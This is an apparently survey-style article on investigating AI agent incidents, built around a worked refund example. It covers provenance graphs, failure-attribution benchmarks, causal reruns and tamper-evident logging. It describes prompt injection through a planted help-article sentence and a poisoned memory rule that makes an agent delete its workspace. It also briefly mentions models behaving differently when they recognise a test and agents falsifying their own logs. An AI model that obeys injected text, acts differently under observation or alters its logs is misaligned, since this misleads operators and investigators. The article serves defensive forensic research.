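The graph has two layers. The static layer contains the parts that exist before a run, such as the model, system prompt, tools, add-on skills, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains what happens during the run, from outside inputs and goals through reasoning and decisions to actions and their results. Some edges connect the layers, for example when an action calls a tool or writes to memory, and others connect agents to each other. Nodes and edges also carry details that matter for security, such as the source of a text,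 whether anyone authenticated it, where a tool's parameters came from and whether the user confirmed the action.

In an audit query, the software finds a suspicious node or edge, traces it back to its origin and forward to its effects, and then checks the whole path against a rule that lists the conditions for a particular kind of attack. Li and colleagues wrote ten of these rules, one for each entry in a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The rule for tool misuse requires dangerous parameters, an untrusted influence on the call and a harmful result outside the agent. The rule for rogue agents requires the fault to come from the agent's own configuration rather than from outside text, so in principle it can distinguish a fault that began in the system prompt from one that began in a retrieved document.

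The graph was built for OpenClaw, an agent that can use local files, email and memory, with GPT-5 as its model. In one of four case studies, an attacker hides a command to delete the agent's workspace in what looks like a maintenance rule, and the agent saves the rule to memory as a user preference. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and runs the command. The audit traces the tool call back to the same command in memory, and from there to the outside input that introduced it.

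The case studies show that the graph can represent a known attack. They report no accuracy figures, and all four cases contain attacks, so they don't show how often a rule would flag a harmless source. In the harmless version of the refund case, for example, a backward trace from the refund would also reach the help article. Unless the harness copied the account number itself and kept its label, a system like NeuroTaint has to estimate which source the number came from, and any wrong estimate becomes an edge in the graph.

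Li and colleagues added recording points to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled each prompt, and they say that coarser logs would leave the graph incomplete. They assume nobody has tampered with the records or the model. Their rules detect an untrusted source or a malicious component, so they would probably miss an action that an ordinary model took without instructions. Tracing that action backward would end at the model's reasoning without revealing anything suspicious.

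### Which agent and which step?

When several agents work together, the investigator may have to find out which one went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and their benchmarks have mostly tested whether a language model can do it by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the agents failed to answer a research question, so the benchmark covers ordinary errors rather than attacks.

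Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error in terms of what would have fixed the run. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. But three experts determined the answers by reading the logs, not by correcting the mistakes and rerunning the systems. The reading took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers, which they settled by discussion.

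Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. Given a whole log at once, it identified the right agent 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 12% to 29% for random guessing. It identified the right step only 4% to 14% of the time, which was worse than guessing on the shorter logs. Processing the log one step at a time raised its step accuracy to between 7% and 26% but lowered its agent accuracy. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

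The results were more useful when combined across runs. For Magentic-One, a system of five agents that supplied 58 of the logs, all three methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. An operator with dozens of similar failures could use this to decide which agent to fix, but someone investigating a single incident couldn't rely on it.

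Later benchmarks are larger or record more. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if the error made it fail, so they knew which error caused each failure without asking experts. *CatchBench* (2026) lists three smaller collections with human labels: AgentErrorBench with 200 runs, CUAErrorBench with 204 and AgentRx with 170. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that another benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the context each agent saw at every step. An investigator would also want this context, because an agent's output can look like a mistake when the agent was responding sensibly to bad input.

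Inserting an error into a run makes it certain which step is faulty, but can also make that step too easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from one system in Who&When Pro. A simple word-counting classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all 311. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59%. The agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the inserted error in almost every run, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

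This matters for tools trained on such data. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the 311 runs, and both scored at least 99.7% on tasks they hadn't trained on. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. Other models trained for failure attribution include AgenTracer and GraphTracer, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses as comparisons. These may not have the same weakness, but an investigator should want to see them tested on failures that weren't deliberately inserted.

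AFTraj, a benchmark with both inserted and natural errors, gives some idea of the difference. Xu and Gao measured how often each method raised its first alarm at the correct turn.

| Method | Inserted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on a model's internal activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
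| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Both classifiers did much worse on natural failures, while the two language models were right a little more than half the time. The natural failures also came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an accuracy of 54.5% is much too low for an investigator to blame one step in a single run.

Some scoring methods hide how often a tool wrongly blames agents. On Aegis, a benchmark in which more than one agent can be at fault, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, but Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of runs.

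Most of these benchmarks also assume that an agent was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. An investigator can't remove such cases in advance, and a tool that always names an agent and a step would be wrong about all of them. The real cause might be a broken service or a fault in the harness.

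There may also be more than one reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces MP-Bench, a set of 289 cases in which experts could give several defensible attributions for the same failure. In the refund case, one expert might choose the step where the agent retrieved the help article and another the step where it decided to pay, since correcting either one would have prevented the loss.

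## Does showing influence establish what caused the action?

The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given event. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. One expert blames the step that retrieved the help article and another blames the decision to pay, though both use this test. Evidence of influence doesn't pass the test by itself, because the help article might have changed only the wording of a refund request that the agent would have made anyway.

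### Where the but-for test fails

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard counterexample to the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Philosophers call this preemption. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either would have been enough. If lightning and an arsonist's match each start a fire that would have burned down the same forest, the test implies that neither was a cause.

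Both problems can arise with agents. Two copies of the same planted sentence can overdetermine a refund. If two help articles name different accounts and the agent pays the account in the first article, removing that article might only make the agent pay the account in the second.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl responded by describing events as variables linked by equations, and then applying the but-for test while holding some of the other variables fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

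1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. With some set of other facts frozen as they actually were, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event would meet the second condition.

In the bottle example, we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then survive if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw makes no difference whichever facts we freeze, so it isn't a cause. In the example of the two help articles, the investigator would freeze the fact that the agent didn't use the second account. No money would then reach an attacker if the first article were absent, so the first article is a cause and the second, like Billy's throw, isn't.

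When lightning and a match could each have started a forest fire alone, the two together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause in its own right. Two identical planted sentences are like the first case because either would have been enough to produce the action, so each would be part of the cause.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one. Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes, and Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim is true only relative to a model. An investigator therefore has to say exactly which outcome needs explaining. For example, "the agent issued a refund" and "the attacker received money" can have different causes.

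### Why one rerun proves little

These definitions suit a system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a recent extension to models that include chance.) Most agents don't behave that way, because the software around the model usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent, where a few different tokens can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human and change the starting point for every later step.

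Suppose the shop's agent issues the refund in 80% of reruns with nothing changed. If an investigator deletes an irrelevant line and reruns the agent once, there is a 20% chance that no refund occurs, and the investigator might blame that line. The but-for test therefore has to compare refund rates with and without the line over many reruns.

Random sampling can still be repeatable. The random numbers come from an algorithm with an internal state, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same weights, context, settings and internal state produce the same tokens, provided the arithmetic is also the same. An investigator could also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token.

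Hosted models' answers to the same request vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The main reason is that a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size changes the order in which the software adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that can change which one ranks first. When the researchers used routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests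 took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 without.

Other software now offers exact repeatability too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem and describes a system, LLM-42, whose overhead depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatability. A shop might therefore turn on repeatability only when its agent can move money.

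Like batch size, the number of graphics processors can affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results generally varied more with four processors than with two, and that 32-bit arithmetic largely removed this variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these effects shift the model's token probabilities, so they may also matter at temperatures above zero.

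Exact repeatability mainly helps an investigator check the record. If an unchanged replay reproduces the original run token for token, the saved context is very probably complete. Exact repeatability is less important for estimating rates, because repeated runs average over small numerical differences. The investigator should still alternate reruns with and without the suspect text, so that a change in server load doesn't affect only one group.

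### What to keep for a rerun

At an incident-response workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that investigations of agents fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. Hydari and Iqbal list the sources of variation in an agent, which suggests what the envelope should contain.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
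|---|---|
| Model weights and exact version | The provider may have updated the model since the incident |
| Exact context, including tool descriptions and retrieved memory | The reruns test a different prompt |
| Sampling settings and, if available, the random state | The rates belong to an agent with different settings |
| Tool responses | A live order database may now show that the refund has been paid |
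| Harness version, including its retry rules and checks | The same model output may lead to a different action |

Sampling settings can greatly change how likely a model is to select a given token. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, the same model scores give the most probable token an 87% chance of selection at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at 2. If the shop rents a hosted model, it can't save the weights, so the investigation depends on the provider keeping that version available. Retention duties in incident rules may determine how much of the other evidence survives.

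### Replaying an agent's run

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several systems that delete, replace or neutralise one event in a recorded run, rerun the agent from there and compare the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes one of these systems and uses an example close to the refund case. In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund, and the agent does so.

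Shah's system can resample the model's choice at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. In the refund case, replacing a tool result would test the effect of the help article, and editing the conversation would test the effect of the system prompt. Switching models would give some evidence about the weights, although another model isn't a neutral replacement the way an unaltered article is.

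Redrawing choices can make an irrelevant step appear to influence the action. If the agent issues the refund 80% of the time, redrawing an irrelevant order lookup still lowers the rate from 100% in the recorded run to about 80%, because the agent makes the refund decision afresh in every rerun. Shah therefore names the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect. After that step, the agent is already committed to the action.

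The step this rule finds in the run may not be where the cause entered. If the planted sentence made the refund almost certain, resampling the decision to pay would change very little. The latest step with a clear effect might then be the search that brought in the article. To test the effect of the planted sentence, the investigator has to change the article's text.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. If the system holds one mistake in place while testing the other, each looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the real total. If it redraws the other mistake as well, each can look almost irrelevant. Shah divides the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the events in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the failure rate when added. In a test with two equally necessary mistakes, the values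 were 0.44 and 0.45, and the total across all steps was 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

The evidence for the system is thin because Shah checked its accuracy only on small artificial examples with known answers, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. Replaying a call to a real payment tool would send real money, so an investigator would have to simulate that tool too.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with slightly edited alternatives and recomputes the steps that depend on it. When it can't execute a step, it uses a model to predict the result. The evidence is then weaker, as it is with the model-judged probe that Cai and colleagues use in NeuroTaint.

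### Two causes of one refund

Suppose the investigator has everything needed for the refund case and reruns the agent from the point where the help article enters the prompt. The investigator tests both the planted sentence and the refund clause (the system prompt's $200 rule). The rates below are invented.

| Planted sentence | Refund clause | Refund issued |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 80% |
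| Removed | Present | 20% |
| Present | Removed | 10% |

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity. For the planted sentence, it is

PN = P(no refund without the sentence | the sentence was present and a refund occurred)

This is the but-for test stated as a probability. Rates alone don't determine its exact value, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the sentence. They do give a lower limit:

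PN ≥ (rate with the text − rate without it) ÷ rate with the text

To see why, imagine 100 runs with both texts present, each paired with the run that the same chance conditions would have produced without the sentence. Of the original runs, 80 end in a refund. Of their partners, only 20 do. Even if all 20 are paired with runs that ended in a refund, the other 60 refunds wouldn't have happened without the sentence:

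PN for the sentence ≥ (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

Removing the clause leaves only ten refunds, so at least 70 of the 80 needed it:

PN for the clause ≥ (0.80 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.875

The upper limit is 1 in both cases. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required that an exposure at least double the risk of harm, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 0.5. The sentence multiplies the refund rate by four and the clause multiplies it by eight, so both would easily meet that standard.

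The two lower limits add up to 1.625, so they must overlap and can't be shares of a single cause. At most 20 of the 80 refunds would have happened without the sentence, and at most 10 without the clause, so at least 50 (62.5%) needed both. Those refunds have no single originating layer, because the retrieved document and the system prompt were both necessary. An investigator who had to name only one would need a reason other than causation, such as who had authority to direct payments.

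Shapley values would divide the effect, but the investigator would also need the refund rate with both texts removed. If that were zero, the sentence's value would be

½ × [(0.80 − 0.20) + (0.10 − 0)] = 0.35

and the clause's would be

½ × [(0.80 − 0.10) + (0.20 − 0)] = 0.45

These add up to the full 0.80. They are a fair way to divide a change in the refund rate, but they don't mean the clause was 56% to blame. The method weights the two orders equally by convention.

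The results also depend on the chosen outcome. Without the planted sentence, the agent can't know the attacker's account number, so the 20% of reruns that still end in a refund presumably pay the customer. If the outcome is "money went to the attacker", the rate without the sentence is close to zero, and the sentence's probability of necessity is close to 1. The clause's probability of necessity stays at 0.875 if every refund made with the sentence present goes to the attacker. The narrower outcome therefore strengthens the evidence that the article was a cause, but it doesn't rule out the system prompt as another.

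Copies of the planted sentence would distort these figures. If two articles contained it, the refund rate might be 80% when either or both were present and 20% when neither was. The lower limit would then be zero for each article considered separately and 0.75 for the pair.

### Assumptions and sampling error

The lower limits are valid only if nothing else affects both whether the text is present and whether the refund occurs. The investigator can arrange this by choosing which text to include and keeping everything else the same. To treat 0.75 as the exact probability instead of a minimum, the investigator would also have to assume that the sentence never prevents a refund. That assumption could be wrong, since a suspicious instruction might make a model refuse a refund it would otherwise have given.

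The reruns also have to resemble the incident. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented figures for a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people who take the drug die, compared with 14 in 1,000 who don't, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only 12.5% of deaths among those who took it. But among 2,000 people who choose for themselves whether to take it, 28 of those who avoid it die. That is 14 per 1,000 of the whole group, the death rate expected from the trial if nobody took the drug. People who avoid the drug therefore account for all the deaths that would have happened without it, so the drug killed everyone who chose it and died. Similarly, a provider could test the planted sentence on a random sample of conversations and find a small average effect, even if the sentence was decisive in the conversation where it did harm.

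With only 50 reruns per row of the table, the results might be 40, 10 and 5 refunds. The 95% confidence intervals for the three rates would be about 67% to 89%, 11% to 33%, and 4% to 21%. Errors in the rates carry over into the lower limits. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) uses the delta method, a standard approximation, to work out how many observations such estimates need. Applying it to the ratios of the rates gives these intervals.

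| Lower limit | Estimate | 50 reruns per row | 500 reruns per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that needed the sentence | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Refunds that needed the clause | 0.875 | 0.71 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Refunds that needed both | 0.625 | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.68 |

Fifty reruns per row are enough to show that both texts mattered, but not that the clause mattered more than the sentence. That would take several hundred, which could be expensive if the agent makes many model calls per run. The intervals account only for random variation between reruns, not for a missing tool response or a model that has changed since the incident.

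### Choosing the replacement text

An investigator who removes a text has to decide what, if anything, to put in its place. Deleting the planted sentence shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. Replacing the whole article with neutral content, as Cai and colleagues do with suspect sources, would also remove its genuine advice about late parcels. The best replacement is probably the version of the article from just before the attacker's edit. The agent could have received that version, and using it tests what would have happened if the attacker had done nothing.

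The refund clause has no such obvious replacement. Deleting it leaves the agent with no rule on refunds. Replacing it with "never issue refunds" tests a ban, which would probably lower the refund rate more than deletion would and make the original clause look more important. Replacing it with "refunds require approval" tests the safeguard that critics are most likely to fault the shop for leaving out. Each version tests something different, so the investigator should report the wording along with the result, and preferably try more than one.

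### Reruns that go a different way

Reruns from the customer's first message may diverge before the agent reads the article. Suppose 30% of them never search for it, and those runs issue refunds 20% of the time. The rate for reruns that were supposed to include the sentence would then be

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

and the lower limit for the sentence would fall from 0.75 to about 0.68, although its effect on the runs that read it hasn't changed. Starting just after the article arrives avoids this.

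If the rerun starts after the agent has written "I should refund this delayed order" in its notes, removing the article leaves the instruction's effect in the prompt. The investigator would have to remove those notes too, or restart from a point before the agent wrote them.

A rerun may also request something the original run never did, such as the customer's earlier orders, so the trace contains no response to return. The investigator can query a saved copy of the database or simulate a response, but shouldn't discard such runs, because the removed text may have been what kept the agent from making the request. It is fairer to count these runs separately and check whether the conclusion holds both if all of them end in a refund and if none do.

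### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently if it can tell that a rerun is a test, which it could infer from unrealistic responses by simulated tools, an old date or an obvious placeholder. If recognizing the test made the agent refuse half the refunds it would otherwise have issued in every row, the rates would be 40%, 10% and 5%, and the lower limits would still be 0.75 and 0.875. If only the replacement text made the agent suspicious, the rates might be 80%, 10% and 5%. The limits would then rise to 0.875 and about 0.94, and both texts would look more important than they were.

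An investigator can reduce this risk by using the original tool responses and natural replacement text. They can also replace an irrelevant passage in the same style. If that also lowers the refund rate, the replacement itself is affecting the agent. Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of a test may help, but the model could notice a test without mentioning it.

### What a provenance record adds

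A rerun can test only the texts that the investigator thinks to remove. Apart from the tool descriptions, the provenance record in the refund case lists four sources: the system prompt, the customer's message, the order record and the help article. Testing every combination of these would take 16 sets of reruns, or 800 runs at 50 per set. With 20 possible sources, there would be over a million combinations. Even the cautious label therefore helps the investigator decide what to test, because it limits the list to what the agent had read.

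The investigator can also use the record to identify what has to be removed together. If the agent summarised the help article and saved the summary to memory, the labels would connect the two, so the investigator would know to remove both. A text search could find two copies of the same planted sentence, and the labels would show how each one reached the prompt.

The list leaves out the model's weights and most faults in the harness. If the refund rate stays at 80% whichever texts the investigator removes, alone or together, the weights and the harness are the next places to look. The investigator could rerun the same prompt with another model, then with the original model in a corrected harness, and compare the refund rates in the same way.

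## Can the records themselves be trusted?

Every rerun in the refund case starts from a stored prompt. If the harness saved only a shortened version, or if someone at the shop edited the saved copy after the loss, the investigator would measure refund rates for a prompt the agent never received.

### What the record has to hold

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record each time information moves, including when a tool result arrives, the harness builds or shortens the prompt, the agent acts or writes to memory, or the harness undoes a step. The table applies their scheme to the refund case and adds what a rerun would need.

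| What to record | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| The exact context of every model call, with a source label on each piece | Four texts and the tool descriptions, including the help article's version number |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and harness, and the sampling settings | Whatever was in use at that moment |
| Every proposed tool call, with the possible sources of each argument | $180 from the order record, the account number from the article |
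| Every policy decision, including rejected calls | The check that allowed a refund under $200 |
| Human approvals, and how often the agent has used each one | None needed |
| Memory reads and writes, with the source of each item | None |
| The result of each action | The payment service's confirmation |

The number of approvals matters because an agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash can reuse one approval. Logs often lack such details. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers ran existing agent logs through software that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the software flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

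Shah and Kathrotia tested their own records on 240 runs, half of which had a deliberately inserted fault. In 98.3% of the faulty runs, tracing back from the failure through the full records found the exact step where the fault began. With only a log of tool calls, the figure was 16.7%. They chose both the faults and the fields meant to catch them, so the high score isn't surprising. Accuracy fell to 48.3% when they removed the fields linking each text to its sources, which is a more informative result.

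### How the evidence disappears

When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. Summaries can also omit where information came from. A summary of the refund conversation might say that late parcels qualify for a refund, without mentioning that this came from a help article.

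Similarly, when an agent merges its stored memories, the merged memory can keep a claim but lose the limits on how far the agent should trust it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

The harness can avoid most of this loss by keeping the full conversation outside the prompt and recording which parts went into each summary. It can also replace old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them. On a coding benchmark, agents using placeholders solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost.

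Even an exact copy of the prompt may not show everything that influenced the model. To avoid repeating work, a model's server keeps a KV cache of intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. If the harness undoes a step, it removes that step's text from the prompt, but the server may still hold the calculations. In tests on seven families of open-weight models, the leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. In those cases, an investigator reading the stored request would not find the text that influenced the decision. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep their state on the server between turns. An operator with its own servers can record which cache each call used, but commercial providers may not reveal this.

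Other evidence is lost over time. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says logs begin to roll over immediately after an incident. She was discussing employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, where records of outgoing connections are usually the first to be lost. Some of her clients searched for three days before discovering that they had never stored the logs she wanted.

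A fixed retention period may be too short for agents with memory. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days and its agent acts on a memory from 40 days ago, the memory's label will point to a deleted conversation. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the source conversation for as long as the memory, which could be longer than any minimum in the incident rules.

### A hash chain

Operators can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

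hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the example system in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word GENESIS in place of the previous entry's hash. Here is a shortened log of the refund case, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
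| 1 | System prompt, version 12 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Customer: "Where is my parcel?" | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Help article 31, version 8 | a940 | 03bd |
| 4 | Refund of $180 | 03bd | e652 |

Suppose an employee changes entry 3 to version 7 of the article, which didn't contain the planted sentence. A program that checks the chain recalculates the hash of entry 3, gets 5f18 instead of 03bd, and reports a mismatch. If the employee also changes the stored hash to 5f18, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because its hash was calculated from 03bd.

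But the employee can also recalculate every later hash, which takes little time and produces a consistent chain that ends in, say, 91c7. The change is detectable only if someone outside the employee's control already has the original final hash, e652. The same is true if the employee deletes entry 4, since the first three entries still form a valid chain.

For this reason, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, recommends regularly signing the latest hash or sending it to a separate trusted service. Anything logged since the last time this was done could be lost or altered unnoticed, so the paper suggests that high-risk systems do it after every privileged action. The shop could do it after every refund.

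*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes the hashes on a public blockchain. The system groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch by hashing the events in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one remains. It combines this hash with the one published for the previous batch and publishes the result. To check that one event belongs to a batch of 100, an investigator needs only seven other hashes from the tree, not the other 99 events. Publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to hold the hashes. If they have, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

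### False and missing entries

If the payment service had received e652 on the day of the refund, the investigator could be confident that nobody had changed those four entries since, but the entries could still have been wrong from the start. A harness that pasted the help article into the system prompt before labelling it would record the operator as the source of the planted sentence, and the hash chain would preserve that mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that when a person or model has inferred a link, protecting it from changes doesn't make it correct.

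Attackers can also target the labels. In the study of existing logs, a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on text inside a tool's output to identify where that output came from. Matching each result to the call the harness actually made fixed this flaw.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim their log is complete. It protects only the events that reach the recorder, so a tool call that bypassed it would leave no gap in the chain. If an attacker takes over the machine, the system can still protect earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true. An investigator can look for omissions by comparing the log with another party's records. If the payment service lists 31 refunds from the shop and the agent's log contains 30, the log is missing one, even if its chain is valid.

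### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A coding agent that can run commands can usually edit files, possibly including its own log. Even without an attacker, it might delete the log while clearing disk space. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a blog post on incident response, adds that an attacker could plant instructions for the agent to suppress or falsify entries.

The harness should write the log entries itself and send them to a store that the agent has no permission to change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises tool calls from outside the agent's machine, keeps all the keys off that machine, and adds every decision to a hash chain. The log also has to be separate from the conversation history, because undoing a step shortens that history and would otherwise remove the record of what the agent did.

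An attacker could still steer the agent onto a route that the harness doesn't log, such as an outside website where agents leave messages for each other, or flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge both problems. They also assume that the operator won't rewrite the log, which an investigator can't assume when the operator might have to pay for the loss. Keeping the log away from the agent doesn't stop the operator from rewriting it, so someone other than the operator has to hold the hashes.

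### The model's account of its reasons

Before requesting the refund, the model might write, "The help centre says delayed orders should be refunded." If the harness saved this sentence, it is good evidence that the model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that the help centre article caused the refund. Like a citation, the sentence is what Wang and colleagues call a declared record. A model can also act on a memory it never mentions. An investigator should therefore look for evidence that corroborates the model's statement.

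The available tests give little reason to trust a model's reasoning before a tool call without checking it. The models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested were usually wrong about which documents they had used, and those that Laddha and colleagues tested rarely mentioned a conflict between instructions. But the first group of models is old, and nobody had asked the second group to explain themselves, so neither result provides an error rate for such reasoning in a current model.

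*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, quotes work that found "promising early signs" in monitoring models' reasoning for problems. It also cites warnings that a model may behave differently when it is aware of being monitored. A model's reasoning could help a monitor catch some problems and still misstate the cause of a particular refund.

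The investigator can still use the sentence about the help centre to decide which text to test first. If removing the article lowers the refund rate in a rerun, that result supports the model's account. If the model hadn't mentioned the article, the omission would be weak evidence that the article didn't influence it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their log. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to record it. But if the harness feeds the reasoning back to the model at the next step, that reasoning is part of the context, and a log without it can't support an exact rerun.

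### Who holds which records

No single party in the refund case has all the evidence.

| Party | Likely records | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model version, server records, any system messages it inserted | Whether the model processed text that is missing from the shop's log |
| Operator (the shop) | Prompts, labels, tool calls, policy decisions | What the harness sent to the model, and which check allowed the refund |
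| Host of the help centre | Edit history, login records | Which account added the planted sentence |
| Payment service | The request it received, the time, the receiving account | What the agent actually did, and where the money went |

Rao and colleagues found the same division in deployed AI systems generally, where developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Companies may be unable to share their part, because logs can contain personal data that they can't legally pass on without consent, and because some companies have made privacy commitments to their business customers. Workshop participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

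Matching the logs is also difficult, because messages take time to arrive and the systems' clocks may show different times. A shared identifier is more reliable than timestamps. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, when one agent gives work to another, the second agent's log includes the hash of the first agent's entry. The shop could similarly send the payment service the hash of its refund entry. If the payment service kept the hash, the shop couldn't later rewrite that entry, or anything before it in the chain, without contradicting the payment service's records.

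### Formats for joining the records

Investigators could combine records more easily if everyone used the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV model is the most general candidate. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes its three core classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for activities). In the refund case, the help article is an entity. The model call is an activity that used the article and generated another entity, the refund request. The record can also name the help centre's editors as the agents responsible for the article.

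This expresses where an instruction came from, but "used" means only that the model call had the article available, not that the article changed the result. Wang and colleagues add stricter relations for cases where it did, which investigators usually have to establish with reruns or similar tests. They also add relations for whether a text supports or contradicts a claim, which have no counterpart in PROV. An operator would need a further extension to record whether the article had authority to direct payments.

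*PROV-AGENT* extends the standard to language-model agents, because earlier extensions for software agents came before them. It has specific records for prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions, so an investigator could connect the prompt containing the article to the response that requested the refund. According to Wang and colleagues, its published description mentions no protection against later changes to the records.

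Operators are more likely to encounter a format from software monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set common names for the records of agent operations and model calls. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, and a trace links the spans of a run. Both documents still had the status "Development" in April 2026. They specify that software built on older versions should not switch to newer ones by default, so two companies' traces may use different names for the same thing.

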